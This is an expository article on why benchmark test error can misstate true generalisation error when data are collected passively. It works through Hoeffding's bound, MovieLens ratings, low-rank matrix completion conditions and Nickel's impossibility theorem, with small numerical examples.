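# When test error says little about true generalisation error: benchmarks that many simple models fit equally well

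## What does a test error estimate, and when is the estimate guaranteed?

A predictive model is a rule that guesses something about a case from a description of it, such as which digit a scanned image shows or how many stars a particular person would give a particular film. Machine learning researchers nearly always judge such models by splitting their data in two, fitting the model to one part, and counting its mistakes on the other. They normally take a low count as evidence that the model will do well on cases nobody has collected yet. For some kinds of data, this inference fails even when the testing is careful, because the data cover only some of the cases that matter, and many simple models fit those cases equally well but disagree about the rest. Maximilian Nickel (2024) formulates this problem mathematically in *No Free Delivery Service*, with a table of film ratings as the main example.

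*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the spread of scoring models on held-back data to DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA had funded early AI researchers who promised working translation and object recognition within months or years and fell far short. In the late 1980s, it began to publish data for narrowly defined problems and to score all entrants on data they had not seen. Modern benchmarks still have the same structure: a prediction problem, a dataset split in two, a scoring rule and a public ranking. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers regard it as essentially solved. How well that figure predicts accuracy on other handwriting depends on how the MNIST digits relate to that handwriting.

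### Test error and true error

A loss function turns a prediction and the right answer into a penalty. For digits the penalty can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for film ratings it can be the gap in stars. The training set is the data that the computer uses to fit the model, and the test set is the data that it never touches during fitting. The test error is the model's average loss on the test set. For a model h and m test cases x₁ to xₘ with right answers y₁ to yₘ, that is

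test error = (1/m) × [ loss(h(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(h(xₘ), yₘ) ].

A model's true error, or generalisation error, is its average loss over all the cases on which people want it to do well, weighted by how much each case counts. Nobody can compute it directly, because that would require the right answer to every case. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares it to the average height of a large population, which we have to estimate from a sample if we can't measure everyone.

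Training error is a poor estimate of generalisation error. A program that stores every training image and looks up its label makes no training errors, but has no basis for labelling new images. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (Younes, 2025) explains that the fitted model depends on the whole training set, so its losses on the training cases are not independent of one another, and their average is typically too low, sometimes by a lot. A separate test set removes that dependence.

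The sampling distribution determines which cases get observed, and the target distribution specifies the cases, with their weights, on which the model is supposed to perform well. Textbook definitions usually treat the two as identical without saying so. Younes assumes the training and test sets are sampled from the same distribution that defines the generalisation error, and Freiesleben and Zezulka define the expected error over whatever distribution the evaluation data came from. Nickel separates the sampling and target distributions, writing them as S and T, and asks what happens when they differ.

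### Hoeffding's bound

When they don't differ, the test error comes with a guarantee, and a remarkably cheap one. It rests on an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1, the model is fixed before anyone consults the test set, and the test set consists of m cases drawn independently from the target distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

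| test error − true error | ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

Here δ is the probability we accept of drawing an unlucky test set, one for which the bound fails. Each test case yields a number between 0 and 1, the model's loss on that case. Because the case came from the target distribution, the expected value of that number is exactly the true error. The m numbers are independent, so high and low values tend to cancel in the average. Hoeffding's inequality, which Younes proves in full, shows that the average exceeds its expected value by more than t with probability at most exp(−2mt²), and the same limit applies to falling short by more than t. The probability of an error larger than t in either direction is therefore at most 2·exp(−2mt²). Setting this limit equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound.

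With 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is ln 40, or about 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of 0.0136. So a model that gets 8% of the test cases wrong has a true error rate between roughly 6.6% and 9.4%, unless the test set was one of the misleading ones, which turn up at most one time in twenty. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. For a margin of 0.01, Dive into Deep Learning gives about 10,000 cases by the usual normal approximation and about 15,000 by Hoeffding's inequality. The second figure covers error in only one direction; covering both takes about 18,400.

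The formula depends only on m and δ, not on the model. It holds for a straight line, a neural network with billions of parameters or a lookup table, whatever algorithm produced them and however skewed the training data were. Nickel regards this as the great strength of the method. Competing models rest on different assumptions about the world, and a test could not be used to check those assumptions if it were valid only for someone who already accepted them.

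The guarantee does require the test cases to be collected in a particular way. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for reading a benchmark score as an expected error: the evaluation data are independent of the models, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. All three can hold when the test cases are drawn from a distribution S that differs from the target T. Each loss still lies between 0 and 1, and the losses are still independent, but the expected value of each is now the model's average loss under S, which need not equal the true error. The test error still lands within 0.0136 of the model's error under S.

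Suppose, for example, that people routinely record only one kind of case, which makes up a fifth of the target, and nobody records the other four fifths. A model has an average loss of 0.05 on the recorded kind and 0.50 on the rest, so its true error is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.41. Its test error on 10,000 recorded cases will be close to 0.05. Collecting ten million recorded cases would shrink the margin of error to about 0.0004, but the estimate would still be close to 0.05 when the true error is 0.41.

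This problem differs from overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data and a fresh test set would reveal this. It also differs from overusing a test set, in which researchers keep choosing models by their scores on the same held-out cases until the choice is fitted to those cases. In the made-up example, the 10,000 cases can be previously unseen and used only once, and a second batch from the same source would still give a similarly reassuring test error.

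### A table that is mostly blank

Film ratings make the gap between S and T easy to see, because we can list every case in advance. In a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, each entry is one user's rating of one film. An entry is observed if the rating is in the data and unobserved if it isn't.

The standard small example is MovieLens 100k, which GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, collected through its film recommendation website, MovieLens, between 19 September 1997 and 22 April 1998. It holds 100,000 ratings, from 1 to 5, by 943 users of 1,682 films. A full table would have 1,586,126 entries, so about 6.3% are observed. GroupLens removed everyone who had rated fewer than 20 films or had left out demographic details, so the data include none of the site's light users.

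GroupLens supplies the MovieLens data with predefined training and test splits, including five that each hold out 20% of the ratings, or 20,000, for testing. If we treat these as independent draws from the process that generates MovieLens ratings, which is a generous assumption, and scale the loss to run from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's bound puts the test error within 0.01 of the error on further ratings from that process. That is a good test set by the usual standards, but it contains only ratings that users chose to give on the site.

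Srebro, Alon and Jaakkola, in *Generalization Error Bounds for Collaborative Prediction with Low-Rank Matrices*, take the true error to be the average loss over all entries in the table, observed or not. Nickel does the same for recommender systems, weighting every user-film pair equally. On MovieLens 100k, the unobserved entries then carry about 94% of the weight. Based on this arithmetic alone, a model that reproduces all 100,000 ratings perfectly could still have a true error anywhere from 0 to 0.94 on the scaled loss.

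Equal weights are debatable. Most people will never watch most of the 1,682 films, and Srebro and colleagues note that some recommenders only have to find a few titles near the top of each user's list, so errors about the others matter little. Still, a recommender has to choose those titles from films the user hasn't rated, which it can only do by predicting unobserved entries. A more modest target would shift some of the weight but leave plenty of it on those entries.

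### Who decides which entries get filled

The guarantee would hold again if the investigator sampled the test entries from the target distribution, which Nickel calls active data collection. For instance, the investigator could draw pairs of user and film at random and obtain those ratings. Srebro and colleagues assume nothing about people's tastes, but they do assume that the observed entries are a uniformly random selection from the table, which they call a strong assumption.

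Passive data collection means recording whatever a system produces, without choosing which entries are observed. Nickel argues that it has become the predominant way to build datasets for modern AI because the domains are now too large to cover by design. Recommender datasets contain opinions on items that a recommender had already selected. Collections of questions and answers about the world come from what people have published on the internet, which is not a random sample of all facts.

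On MovieLens, the selection is visible in some detail. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, went through the site as users and then analysed about 4.2 million ratings from 2015 to 2018. A newcomer first spreads points over groups of films. The site then shows a personal list from a restricted pool of mostly well-known titles, and the newcomer must rate 15 films before the full system opens. After that, a recommendation algorithm picks further films to show for rating. In the 2015 data, all users' first 15 ratings together covered 2,240 of the 15,160 films rated at any stage. Nearly half of the users gave all their ratings within a single day, so many of the ratings were given from memory, long after the user had seen the film, and were prompted by whatever was on the page.

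These figures come from a later version of the site than the one behind MovieLens 100k, so they don't show how strong the effect was in 1997. They do make it hard to treat the observed entries as a random selection. Fan and colleagues add that, before a redesign in November 2014, the site recommended films for rating strictly by the user's predicted rating, so users were less likely to be shown films they were predicted to dislike.

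### Rank, and the task of filling the table

Filling in 1.5 million blanks requires some assumption about the table. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, consider a partly answered survey, with a row for each person and a column for each question, and remark that everyone would agree the missing answers can't be recovered without additional information. The usual assumption is that the table has low rank, where the rank is the number of hidden factors needed to generate it. A table of numbers is called a matrix, and filling in its unobserved entries from the observed ones is called matrix completion.

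Here is a small table of scores out of twelve, with one entry missing.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | ? |
| Cara | 3 | 6 | 12 |

One hidden factor explains all eight observed scores. If Ana, Ben and Cara have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the films have the values 1, 2 and 4, each score is the person's value times the film's. A table filled in this way has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of every other row. If the whole table must have rank one, the missing score has to be 8, but if it may have rank two, the missing score can be any number. A score of 5, for example, would require a second factor that matters only for Ben and Film C, and the eight observed scores would stay the same.

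In a table of rank two, each entry is the sum of two such products. One might be a user's liking for action times the amount of action in the film, and the other the same for romance, though the factors need not correspond to anything with a name. People commonly expect film ratings to have roughly this form because, as Candès and Recht explain, only a few factors are thought to shape a person's tastes.

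Assuming low rank can greatly reduce how many numbers must be estimated. A square table with n rows and n columns has n² entries, but at rank r only (2n − r)r numbers are free to vary. A table the size of MovieLens 100k has 1,586,126 entries, but only 26,150 free numbers at rank 10. The dataset's 100,000 ratings exceed that number, but whether they are enough also depends on where they fall in the table. Candès and Recht point out that if a row has no observed entry, no method can recover it, even at rank one and with every other row complete.

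## How can simple models agree on every observed entry and differ on the rest?

In an example table with four users and four films, users 1 and 2 have rated only films 1 and 2, users 3 and 4 have rated only films 3 and 4, and all eight ratings are 1.

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | ? |
| User 2 | 1 | 1 | ? | ? |
| User 3 | ? | ? | 1 | 1 |
| User 4 | ? | ? | 1 | 1 |

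If the full table has rank one, each entry is a number for the user times a number for the film. The users can have the factors 1, 1, t and t, and the films 1, 1, 1/t and 1/t, for any nonzero t. The upper-left entries are then 1 × 1 and the lower-right entries t × 1/t. Both equal 1, so the model reproduces all eight observed ratings whatever t is. But it predicts t for the missing entries in the lower left and 1/t for those in the upper right.

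Holding out a rating doesn't help to choose between these models. If we hide user 1's rating of film 1, the other ratings still determine it. Users 1 and 2 gave film 2 the same rating, and in a rank-one table their rows are multiples of each other, so they must agree on film 1 too. User 2 rated film 1 as 1, so the model correctly predicts 1 for user 1. The same argument works for the other seven ratings, so a researcher who hid each rating in turn, refitted the model and checked the prediction would record a test error of zero all eight times.

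If the true model has t = 1, every entry in the full table is 1. A model with t = 5 predicts 5 for four of the missing entries and 0.2 for the other four. The squared errors are 16 and 0.64, so the mean squared error over all sixteen entries is (4 × 16 + 4 × 0.64)/16 = 4.16. For a general t, this error is ((t − 1)² + (1/t − 1)²)/4, which has no upper limit. The model with t = 5 is no more complex than the true one, since both have rank one.

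Real ratings have a fixed scale, which narrows the choice of models. Suppose all eight ratings are 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The missing entries are then 3t and 3/t, and both stay on the scale only if t lies between 0.6 and about 1.67. At the upper end, the model predicts 5 and 1.8 where the truth is 3, so its mean squared error is 1.36 even though its test error is still zero. How much the scale helps depends on the ratings. If all eight were 1, t would have to be exactly 1.

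*Partial Matrix Completion* (Kanade, Hazan and Kalai, 2022) describes a larger version of the same table, with ratings from −1 to 1. Some users watch only comedies, others watch only horror films, and every recorded rating is 1. The missing half of the table could be all 1, if everyone likes every film, or all −1, if people watch only the genre they like. These are the cases t = 1 and t = −1, and a model that predicts the wrong value is off by the full width of the scale on half of the table.

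### Blocks with no link between them

The obstacle in these tables is easier to see in the sample graph. This graph has a node for each row and each column, and it links a row to a column wherever the data contain the corresponding entry. For the four-by-four table, the graph has two separate pieces.

At rank one, two users who have rated the same film can be compared directly, because the ratio of their ratings equals the ratio of their factors. If the second user shares another film with a third, the comparison extends to the third user, and so on along any path in the graph. No path connects the two pieces, so the observed entries don't determine how the factors in one piece compare with those in the other. The number t is that missing comparison. Candès and Recht prove this by reversing the sign of every factor in one piece. The observed entries stay the same, but the unobserved entries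 that pair a user in one piece with a film in the other change sign, so at least two tables fit.

A connected sample graph is also enough to determine the missing entries. Zhang, Dumitriu and Nie (2026) restate the full rule in *Rank One Completion for Higher Order Tensors*. Suppose none of the observed entries is zero and at least one rank-one table fits them. Then that table is the only one that fits if and only if the sample graph is connected. Zeros need separate treatment because comparing entries by ratios would require dividing by them. In the four-by-four table, one more rating would determine all the missing entries. If user 1 gives film 3 a 1, then 1/t = 1, and the seven entries still missing must all be 1.

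Data from a large film website are unlikely to split this cleanly, since a few famous titles that nearly everyone has rated would join most users into one connected group. Kanade and colleagues give a more plausible case, in which users in two countries rate only films from their own country. Above rank one, a connected graph is no longer enough to determine the missing entries, because a single shared film cannot fix the comparison for several factors at once.

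### Rows with too few entries

A user's missing ratings can also be undetermined because the user has rated too few films. In a table of rank k, each user has k factors, and each rating gives one equation for them. Suppose the rank is two and we know exactly how much action and romance every film contains. A user has rated only one film, which has one unit of each, and gave it a 4. We learn only that the user's liking for action and liking for romance add up to 4. The pairs (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) all fit that rating, but they predict ratings of 4, 2 and 0 for a film with one unit of action and no romance.

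In general, a user with l ratings in a rank-k table keeps at least k − l free directions, even when every film's factors are known. There may be more, because two ratings can carry the same information. If the user's second film has two units of each ingredient, its equation is the first one multiplied by two. The same holds for a film with few ratings, even when every user's factors are known. *The Algebraic Combinatorial Approach for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Király, Theran and Tomioka, 2015) uses this fact in a proof.

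A held-out test can partly expose this problem, because hiding one of a light user's ratings leaves even fewer to predict it from. But light users contribute little to a randomly chosen test set. If 900 users have rated 5 films each and 100 users have rated 500 each, the light users make up 90% of the rows but only about 8% of the ratings. A model could be useless for nearly all of them and still have a low average test error. GroupLens removed the lightest users from MovieLens 100k but set no minimum number of ratings per film.

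### Counting free parameters

Both problems leave the model with freedom that the data don't remove, so it seems natural to count. A table with m rows, n columns and rank r has r factors for each row and each column, or r(m + n) numbers. Some of these are redundant. At rank one, doubling every user's factor and halving every film's leaves every entry unchanged. At rank r, as Singer and Cucuringu (2009), in *Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory*, explain, any invertible r × r matrix can mix the factors in this harmless way, which accounts for r² of the numbers. That leaves

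free parameters = r(m + n) − r² = r(m + n − r).

The harmless rescaling applies to the whole table, whereas the t in the four-by-four example rescales only one block, so it changes the missing entries.

A dataset can't determine a typical table of a given rank if it has fewer observed entries than the table has free parameters, wherever those entries fall. A table the size of MovieLens 100k has 98,306 free parameters at rank 38 and 100,854 at rank 39, so 100,000 ratings are too few from rank 39 upwards.

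Observing as many entries as there are free parameters does not guarantee that only one table fits. The four-by-four table has 1 × (4 + 4 − 1) = 7 free parameters and eight observed entries, yet infinitely many rank-one tables fit. Within each block, any three ratings determine the fourth, so one rating is redundant. The eight ratings therefore impose only six independent constraints, which leaves one parameter, t, free. Singer and Cucuringu show that the smallest sets of entries that determine a rank-one table are those whose graph is a tree, meaning that it is connected and contains no loops. A tree on eight nodes has seven links, so seven well-placed ratings would have been enough.

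The count can still fail when we apply it to every part of the table separately to catch any block that uses up more than its share of entries. Király and colleagues give a five-by-five pattern for rank two where this happens. An x marks an observed entry.

| | Col 1 | Col 2 | Col 3 | Col 4 | Col 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x | x | x | ? | ? |
| Row 2 | x | x | x | ? | ? |
| Row 3 | x | x | ? | x | x |
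| Row 4 | ? | ? | x | x | x |
| Row 5 | ? | ? | x | x | x |

The table has 2 × (5 + 5 − 2) = 16 free parameters and 16 observed entries, and no part of it has more observed entries than free parameters. In a rank-two table, every three-by-three block has determinant zero, so eight of its entries normally fix the ninth. The upper-left and lower-right blocks are each missing only the table's centre entry. Each block's ratings therefore fix that entry, and the two values must match, so one of the 16 constraints is redundant and only 15 remain for 16 parameters.

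For example, let the entry in row i and column j of a 5 × 5 matrix be 1 + pᵢqⱼ, where the values of p are 1, 2, 0, t and 2t, and those of q are 1, 2, 0, 1/t and 2/t. All 16 observed entries are the same for every t, but the eight missing entries in the corners change with t. This happens even though the sample graph is connected and every row and column has at least three observed entries, one more than the rank.

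### Which single entries are completable?

The centre entry of that five-by-five table is completable even though the table as a whole is not. This matters for a recommender, which only has to predict particular entries. Király and colleagues prove that whether an entry of a generic table is completable depends only on the rank and on which positions the data cover, not on the observed values. A table is generic if there are no special coincidences among its values. Tables whose factors are drawn at random from a continuous distribution are generic with probability one.

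The theorem makes it possible to check predictions without looking at any ratings. Király and colleagues' algorithm fills in random factors of the assumed rank and computes how each entry of the resulting table responds to small changes in them. It then checks whether the unobserved entry's response is a weighted sum of the observed entries' responses. If it is, any small change to the factors that keeps all the observed entries fixed also keeps this one fixed. If it isn't, some change to the factors alters the unobserved entry but none of the observed ones, as changing t does.

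An entry can pass this check and still have more than one possible value, because the check covers only small changes. Singer and Cucuringu illustrate the possibilities with a rank-two table that is symmetric about its diagonal.

| | Col 1 | Col 2 | Col 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 8 | 13 |

If only the 13 is missing, setting the determinant to zero gives a linear equation whose only solution is 13. If the two 3s are missing, symmetry requires them to be equal, and the equation is quadratic, with solutions 3 and 3.4. No gradual change leads from one solution to the other, so the algorithm's check would not detect the ambiguity. If the 5 and the 13 are missing, there is one equation for two unknowns, and infinitely many pairs work, such as 6 and 11.

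These arguments depend heavily on the table being generic, and a table of film ratings may not be. Ratings are whole or half stars, many users give the same few values repeatedly, and nobody expects the full table to have exactly low rank. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Matrix Completion with Deterministic Sampling*, object that data tables in modern applications need not be generic, so conditions proved for generic tables guarantee nothing about a particular one. They look for a condition that takes the table's values into account.

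### The k-core and the isomeric condition

For generic tables, a simple procedure finds many of the entries that are not completable. It deletes every row and column with fewer than k links from the sample graph. This leaves other nodes with fewer links, so it repeats the step until no more deletions are needed. The result is the k-core, the largest part of the graph in which every node has at least k links within that part. Even a user with many ratings can be deleted. At k = 3, someone who has rated ten films, eight of which nobody else has rated, loses those eight in the first round and is deleted in the second, with only two links left.

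Király and colleagues prove that, in a generic table of rank r, an unobserved entry is completable only if its row and column both belong to the r-core. This is because determining a user's r factors takes at least r ratings, and those ratings help only if other users' ratings determine the factors of the films.

Liu and colleagues' isomeric condition depends on the values in the complete table as well as on which entries are observed. For each column, the rows with an observed entry in that column must, when their missing entries are included, have the same rank as the whole table. The same must hold with rows and columns exchanged. In the film example, the films a user has rated must together vary in every factor that matters anywhere in the table. If the table has rank two, a user who has rated twenty films, all with equal amounts of action and romance, fails the condition.

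If a table fails the condition, infinitely many other tables of the same or lower rank fit the observed entries equally well. In that user's case, the twenty films determine only the sum of the two likings. We can raise the liking for action by any amount and lower the liking for romance by the same amount without changing any of the twenty predictions. Each such change alters the predictions for pure action films, but it affects only one user's factors, so the table's rank doesn't increase.

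Nickel derives a k-core condition from the isomeric condition. Fewer than k rows can't have rank k, so a table of rank k can satisfy the isomeric condition only if every row and column has at least k observed entries. The whole sample graph is then its own k-core. Nickel calls such a graph "k-connected", which is a little misleading because the graph can be disconnected, unlike a k-connected graph in ordinary graph theory.

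In the four-by-four table, every row and every column has two links, so the entire graph is a 2-core, which is more than rank one requires. The table with every entry equal to 1 also satisfies the isomeric condition, since any two of its rows have rank one, like the whole table. Yet every nonzero t fits, so the two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Liu and colleagues make the same point with a two-by-two table in which only the diagonal entries are observed, and both are 1. The two missing entries can be any numbers whose product is 1, such as 1 and 1 or 10/9 and 9/10.

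That limitation doesn't weaken Nickel's main argument, that no estimate computed from the observed data can recover the true error, because the argument starts from tables that fail the condition. For a real dataset, though, it means that the share of users inside the k-core is only an upper limit on the share whose missing ratings the data determine at rank k, and the real share may be much lower. Stronger conditions do guarantee a unique completion, but they require considerably more than a minimum number of links.

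### Tables that look simpler than they are

The discussion so far has taken the rank as given, but in practice it is unknown, and allowing one more factor than the data seem to need can leave unobserved entries undetermined. Kanade and colleagues consider data in which every recorded rating is 1. The all-ones table fits and has rank one. Changing any single unobserved entry to −1 gives the all-ones table plus a table that is zero everywhere except for one −2. Each of these has rank one, so their sum has rank at most two. If rank two is allowed, any one unobserved entry could therefore be 1 or −1, even if it is the only entry missing from a table of a million.

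A single gap in a large generic table of rank two is completable by the theorem about generic tables, but the theorem does not cover the all-ones table, which is not generic. The equation that would normally determine the missing value sets a three-by-three determinant to zero. In that equation, the missing value is multiplied by the determinant of a two-by-two block of observed entries. Every such block in the all-ones table has determinant zero, so the missing value drops out. Real data can come close to this case when almost everyone likes a popular film.

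One flipped entry barely affects the average error, adding 0.000004 to the mean squared error in a table of 1,000 by 1,000 entries. It matters more for a cautious policy of trusting only the predictions on which all fitting models agree. With these data and rank two, that policy would leave no predictions to trust. Kanade and colleagues therefore set out to bound the average error over a chosen set of entries rather than guarantee each one.

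Researchers who infer the rank from the data face a related problem. Pimentel-Alarcón and Nowak, in *A Converse to Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, point out that trying tables of rank one, then rank two, and so on until one fits gives only a lower limit on the true rank. In their example, the top-left entry is missing and the observed entries in each column share one nonzero value, as if every viewer of a film had given it the same rating. A table of rank one fits these entries perfectly, but the full table has rank one only if the missing entry equals the rest of its column. With any other value, it has rank two. The first user may be the only person who disliked the first film, and the other ratings provide no evidence about that.

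A genericity assumption resolves this case. If the columns were random draws from a space of two or more dimensions, the fully observed columns would almost surely not be multiples of one another. They are, so the rank must be one. The assumption helps little if the whole first row is missing. The first row could then be any multiple of a visible row, so infinitely many rank-one tables fit the data, and the true table may still have rank two.

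## Why can no calculation on the observed data recover the true error?

Suppose two complete tables, f and g, both agree with every observed entry and satisfy everything we are willing to assume, such as a limit on the rank. Nickel calls such tables possible worlds. One of them is the real table, but we don't know which. Any estimate of a model h's true error is calculated from the model and the observed data. These are the same in both worlds, so the estimate is the same number θ in both.

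The model's true error can still differ between the two worlds. Write L_f(h) for the average loss of h over the target distribution if f is the real table, and L_g(h) for its average loss if g is. The distances from θ to these two numbers add up to at least the distance between them:

|θ − L_f(h)| + |θ − L_g(h)| ≥ |L_f(h) − L_g(h)|.

At least one of the distances on the left must therefore be at least half the right-hand side, so the estimate is wrong by at least half the difference between the true errors in one of the two worlds.

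The bound is simplest when the model h is one of the two tables. If h equals f, its true error is zero in world f and d(f, g), the average loss between f and g, in world g. Any estimate is then wrong by at least d(f, g)/2 in one of the worlds.

In the four-by-four table with eight observed ratings of 1, the tables with t = 1 and t = 5 both fit, and the mean squared error between them is 4.16. If the model is the table with t = 5, its true error is 0 if t is really 5 and 4.16 if t is really 1. The observed data are the same in both cases, so any estimate calculated from them is off by at least 2.08 in one case. An estimate of 2.08 is off by exactly 2.08 in both. The ordinary test error, which is 0, is correct in the first case and 4.16 too low in the second. A fixed rating scale reduces the unavoidable mistake but does not eliminate it. For the table of 3s on a scale from 1 to 5, where the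 error could reach 1.36, the unavoidable mistake is still 0.68.

### Cross-validation, reweighting and imputation

Cross-validation repeats the held-out test, hiding a different part of the data each time. All the parts come from the same observed entries, so the result is the same in world f and world g. If the researcher picks the parts at random, the result can vary from run to run, but each possible result has the same probability in both worlds. Every result differs from at least one of the two true errors by at least half the gap between them, so in one of the worlds the estimate is off by at least that much in at least half of the runs.

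Reweighting is meant to correct for a sampling distribution that differs from the target. If an entry had a one in ten chance of being observed, its loss is counted ten times, because it also represents nine similar entries that are missing. This can correct a sample with too many action fans. But in the four-by-four table, the model with t = 5 has zero loss on all eight observed ratings, so any weighted average of those losses is also zero. Nickel stresses that the impossibility result covers such estimators, including those from causal inference, even though they were designed for this kind of mismatch.

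A researcher could also fill the gaps with a second model's predictions and score the first model against them. The second model is fitted to the same eight ratings, so its predictions don't depend on which world is real either.

An estimate can only improve on the bound by using something that differs between the worlds or rules one of them out. A single rating of film 3 by user 1 would be enough. An assumption about why people rate the films they do might also work. If we are sure that people avoid genres they dislike, the lack of horror ratings from comedy fans is evidence about the missing entries. But the observed ratings can't confirm that assumption, since they would look the same if comedy fans hadn't heard of the horror films.

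### Why this doesn't refute random test sets

The argument applies to every incomplete table, so it may seem to rule out even standard error bounds. Suppose a table has a million entries, and a researcher checks a fixed model on 10,000 of them, drawn at random, and finds no mistakes. The model could be right everywhere or, if no assumption excludes it, wrong on all 990,000 unchecked entries. Any estimate of the true error is then off by at least 0.495 in one of these cases. Yet Hoeffding's bound, with its usual 5% allowance for unlucky draws, puts the true error below 0.0136.

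Both statements are correct. Hoeffding's bound holds the table fixed and limits how often the error on a random draw of test entries will be far from the error on the whole table. A model that is wrong on 99% of the table could still make no mistakes on 10,000 test entries, but a random draw would practically never produce that result. Even if the model were wrong on only 1,000 of the million entries, a draw without mistakes would come up less than once in 20,000 attempts.

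We can't rule out either world this way if the entries on which they differ could never have been observed. If users 1 and 2 never come across films 3 and 4, and users 3 and 4 never come across films 1 and 2, the same eight ratings are equally likely whether t = 1 or t = 5, so collecting data for longer wouldn't help.

In intermediate cases, the dataset may or may not include an entry on which f and g differ. Let q be the probability that it does, and suppose that the choice of entries doesn't depend on their values. For a model chosen in advance, any estimation procedure has probability at least (1 − q)/2, in at least one of the two worlds, of missing the true error by at least half the difference between the model's true errors in those worlds. This bound is one half at q = 0 and falls to zero as q approaches 1.

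### When is the error on a target identified?

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind for classifiers, models that assign each case to a category, its label. They imagine a researcher who knows the full distribution of cases and labels in the source, where the labelled data come from, and the full distribution of cases in the target, but not their labels. Small samples are therefore no obstacle. If the classifier can be any function, its accuracy on the target can be determined if and only if this knowledge and the researcher's assumptions leave only one possibility for how labels depend on cases in the target.

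If only one possibility is left, the researcher can calculate the error. For the other direction, suppose two possibilities remain, under which a case x has label 1 with probability p(x) or p′(x). Garg and colleagues build a classifier that predicts 0 wherever p is larger than p′ and 1 wherever p is smaller. Wherever the two differ, the classifier predicts the label that is less likely under p than under p′, so its error is higher under p. The difference in error is the average of |p(x) − p′(x)| over the target distribution. If the two possibilities disagree on a fifth of the cases, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the errors differ by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and any estimate is off by at least 0.04 under one of them.

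We can sometimes know a classifier's error even when some labels are unknown. Suppose we know that a user likes exactly one of two unseen films, but not which one. A model that predicts "dislike" for both will be wrong exactly once. A model that predicts "like" for the first and "dislike" for the second will be wrong either twice or not at all, so we can't know its error until we learn which film the user likes.

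Garg and colleagues discuss two standard assumptions that each make the labels identifiable. Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but a given case keeps the same chance of each label, and every case in the target could also have occurred in the source. Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the cases with any given label look the same as before. If either assumption holds, the right reweighting gives the correct error on the target. They use a pair of bell curves to show that the two assumptions can give different errors for the same data.

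In a made-up example, half the patients in one hospital have an infection, and 80% of the infected patients and 20% of the others have a cough. In a second hospital, 32% of patients have a cough, and nobody has been tested for the infection. A model that predicts "not infected" for everyone has an error equal to the infection rate. Under covariate shift, 80% of the coughing patients and 20% of the rest are infected, as in the first hospital, so the error in the second hospital is 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.392. Under label shift, infected and uninfected patients cough at the same rates as in the first hospital. Only an infection rate of 20% would then produce coughs in 32% of patients, so the error is 0.2. The records from both hospitals are compatible with either error.

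In a table of ratings, each pair of user and film is a case, and its rating is the label. If ratings are noise-free, a pair has the same rating whether or not anyone records it, so one half of the covariate-shift assumption holds automatically. The difficulty is with the other half, which statisticians call overlap. It requires every case that counts in the target to have some chance of being observed.

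Garg and colleagues still propose an estimator, which uses the confidence that many classifiers report with each prediction. It finds the confidence threshold below which the share of source cases equals the classifier's error rate on the source. The share of target cases below that threshold is its estimate of the error on the target. On a range of image and text benchmarks, it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. The researchers acknowledge that, by their own theorem, it must fail under some shifts. An estimator can therefore work well on the shifts people usually meet despite such an impossibility proof, but its success depends on something about those shifts that no one can verify from source labels and unlabelled target cases.

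### Nickel's theorem, step by step

The two-world argument needs two possible worlds that are far apart. Nickel gives a condition on the sample graph that guarantees infinitely many possible worlds and asks how often an estimate is right when one of them is drawn at random.

The set-up has four parts: a set of assumptions, a fixed dataset, a target distribution, and a probability distribution over the possible worlds. For a chosen margin ε and failure probability δ, Nickel calls the set-up test-valid if there is at least one model h with

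P( |θ − L_f(h)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability refers to the random choice of the world f. The set-up is test-invalid if the estimate misses by more than ε with probability above δ for every model. Since a single well-estimated model would be enough for validity, invalidity is a strong claim. The definition also counts a set-up as invalid if no world satisfies both the data and the assumptions, which matters for real ratings because they rarely fit a low-rank table exactly.

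Corollary 1 in Nickel's paper gives a necessary condition for validity. If θ is within ε of the true error, then the true error is at most θ + ε. A test-valid set-up must therefore contain a model with

P( L_f(h) ≤ θ + ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A set-up is invalid if every model's true error exceeds θ + ε too often.

Lemma 1 concerns tables of rank at most k. Nickel concludes that if some row or column lies outside the k-core of the sample graph, the possible worlds form a non-empty vector space, which means that adding possible worlds together or multiplying one by any number gives another possible world. The proof combines two facts about the isomeric condition from the previous section. A table of rank k can't satisfy the condition if a row or column has fewer than k observed entries, and if a table fails the condition, infinitely many other tables of equal or lower rank match the same observed entries.

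Lemma 2 also assumes a uniform distribution over these worlds and a target that weights all entries equally. Nickel concludes that the set-up is then test-invalid in the most extreme way, because for every model, every estimate and every margin ε, the probability that the estimate is within ε of the true error is zero. The proof has two cases. If the model fits the observed data, it is one of the possible worlds, and the others extend away from it without limit, so a randomly chosen world is almost certain to be far away. If the model doesn't fit the data, Nickel replaces it with the nearest possible world and shows that the original model's true error is at least the distance from that replacement to the real table.

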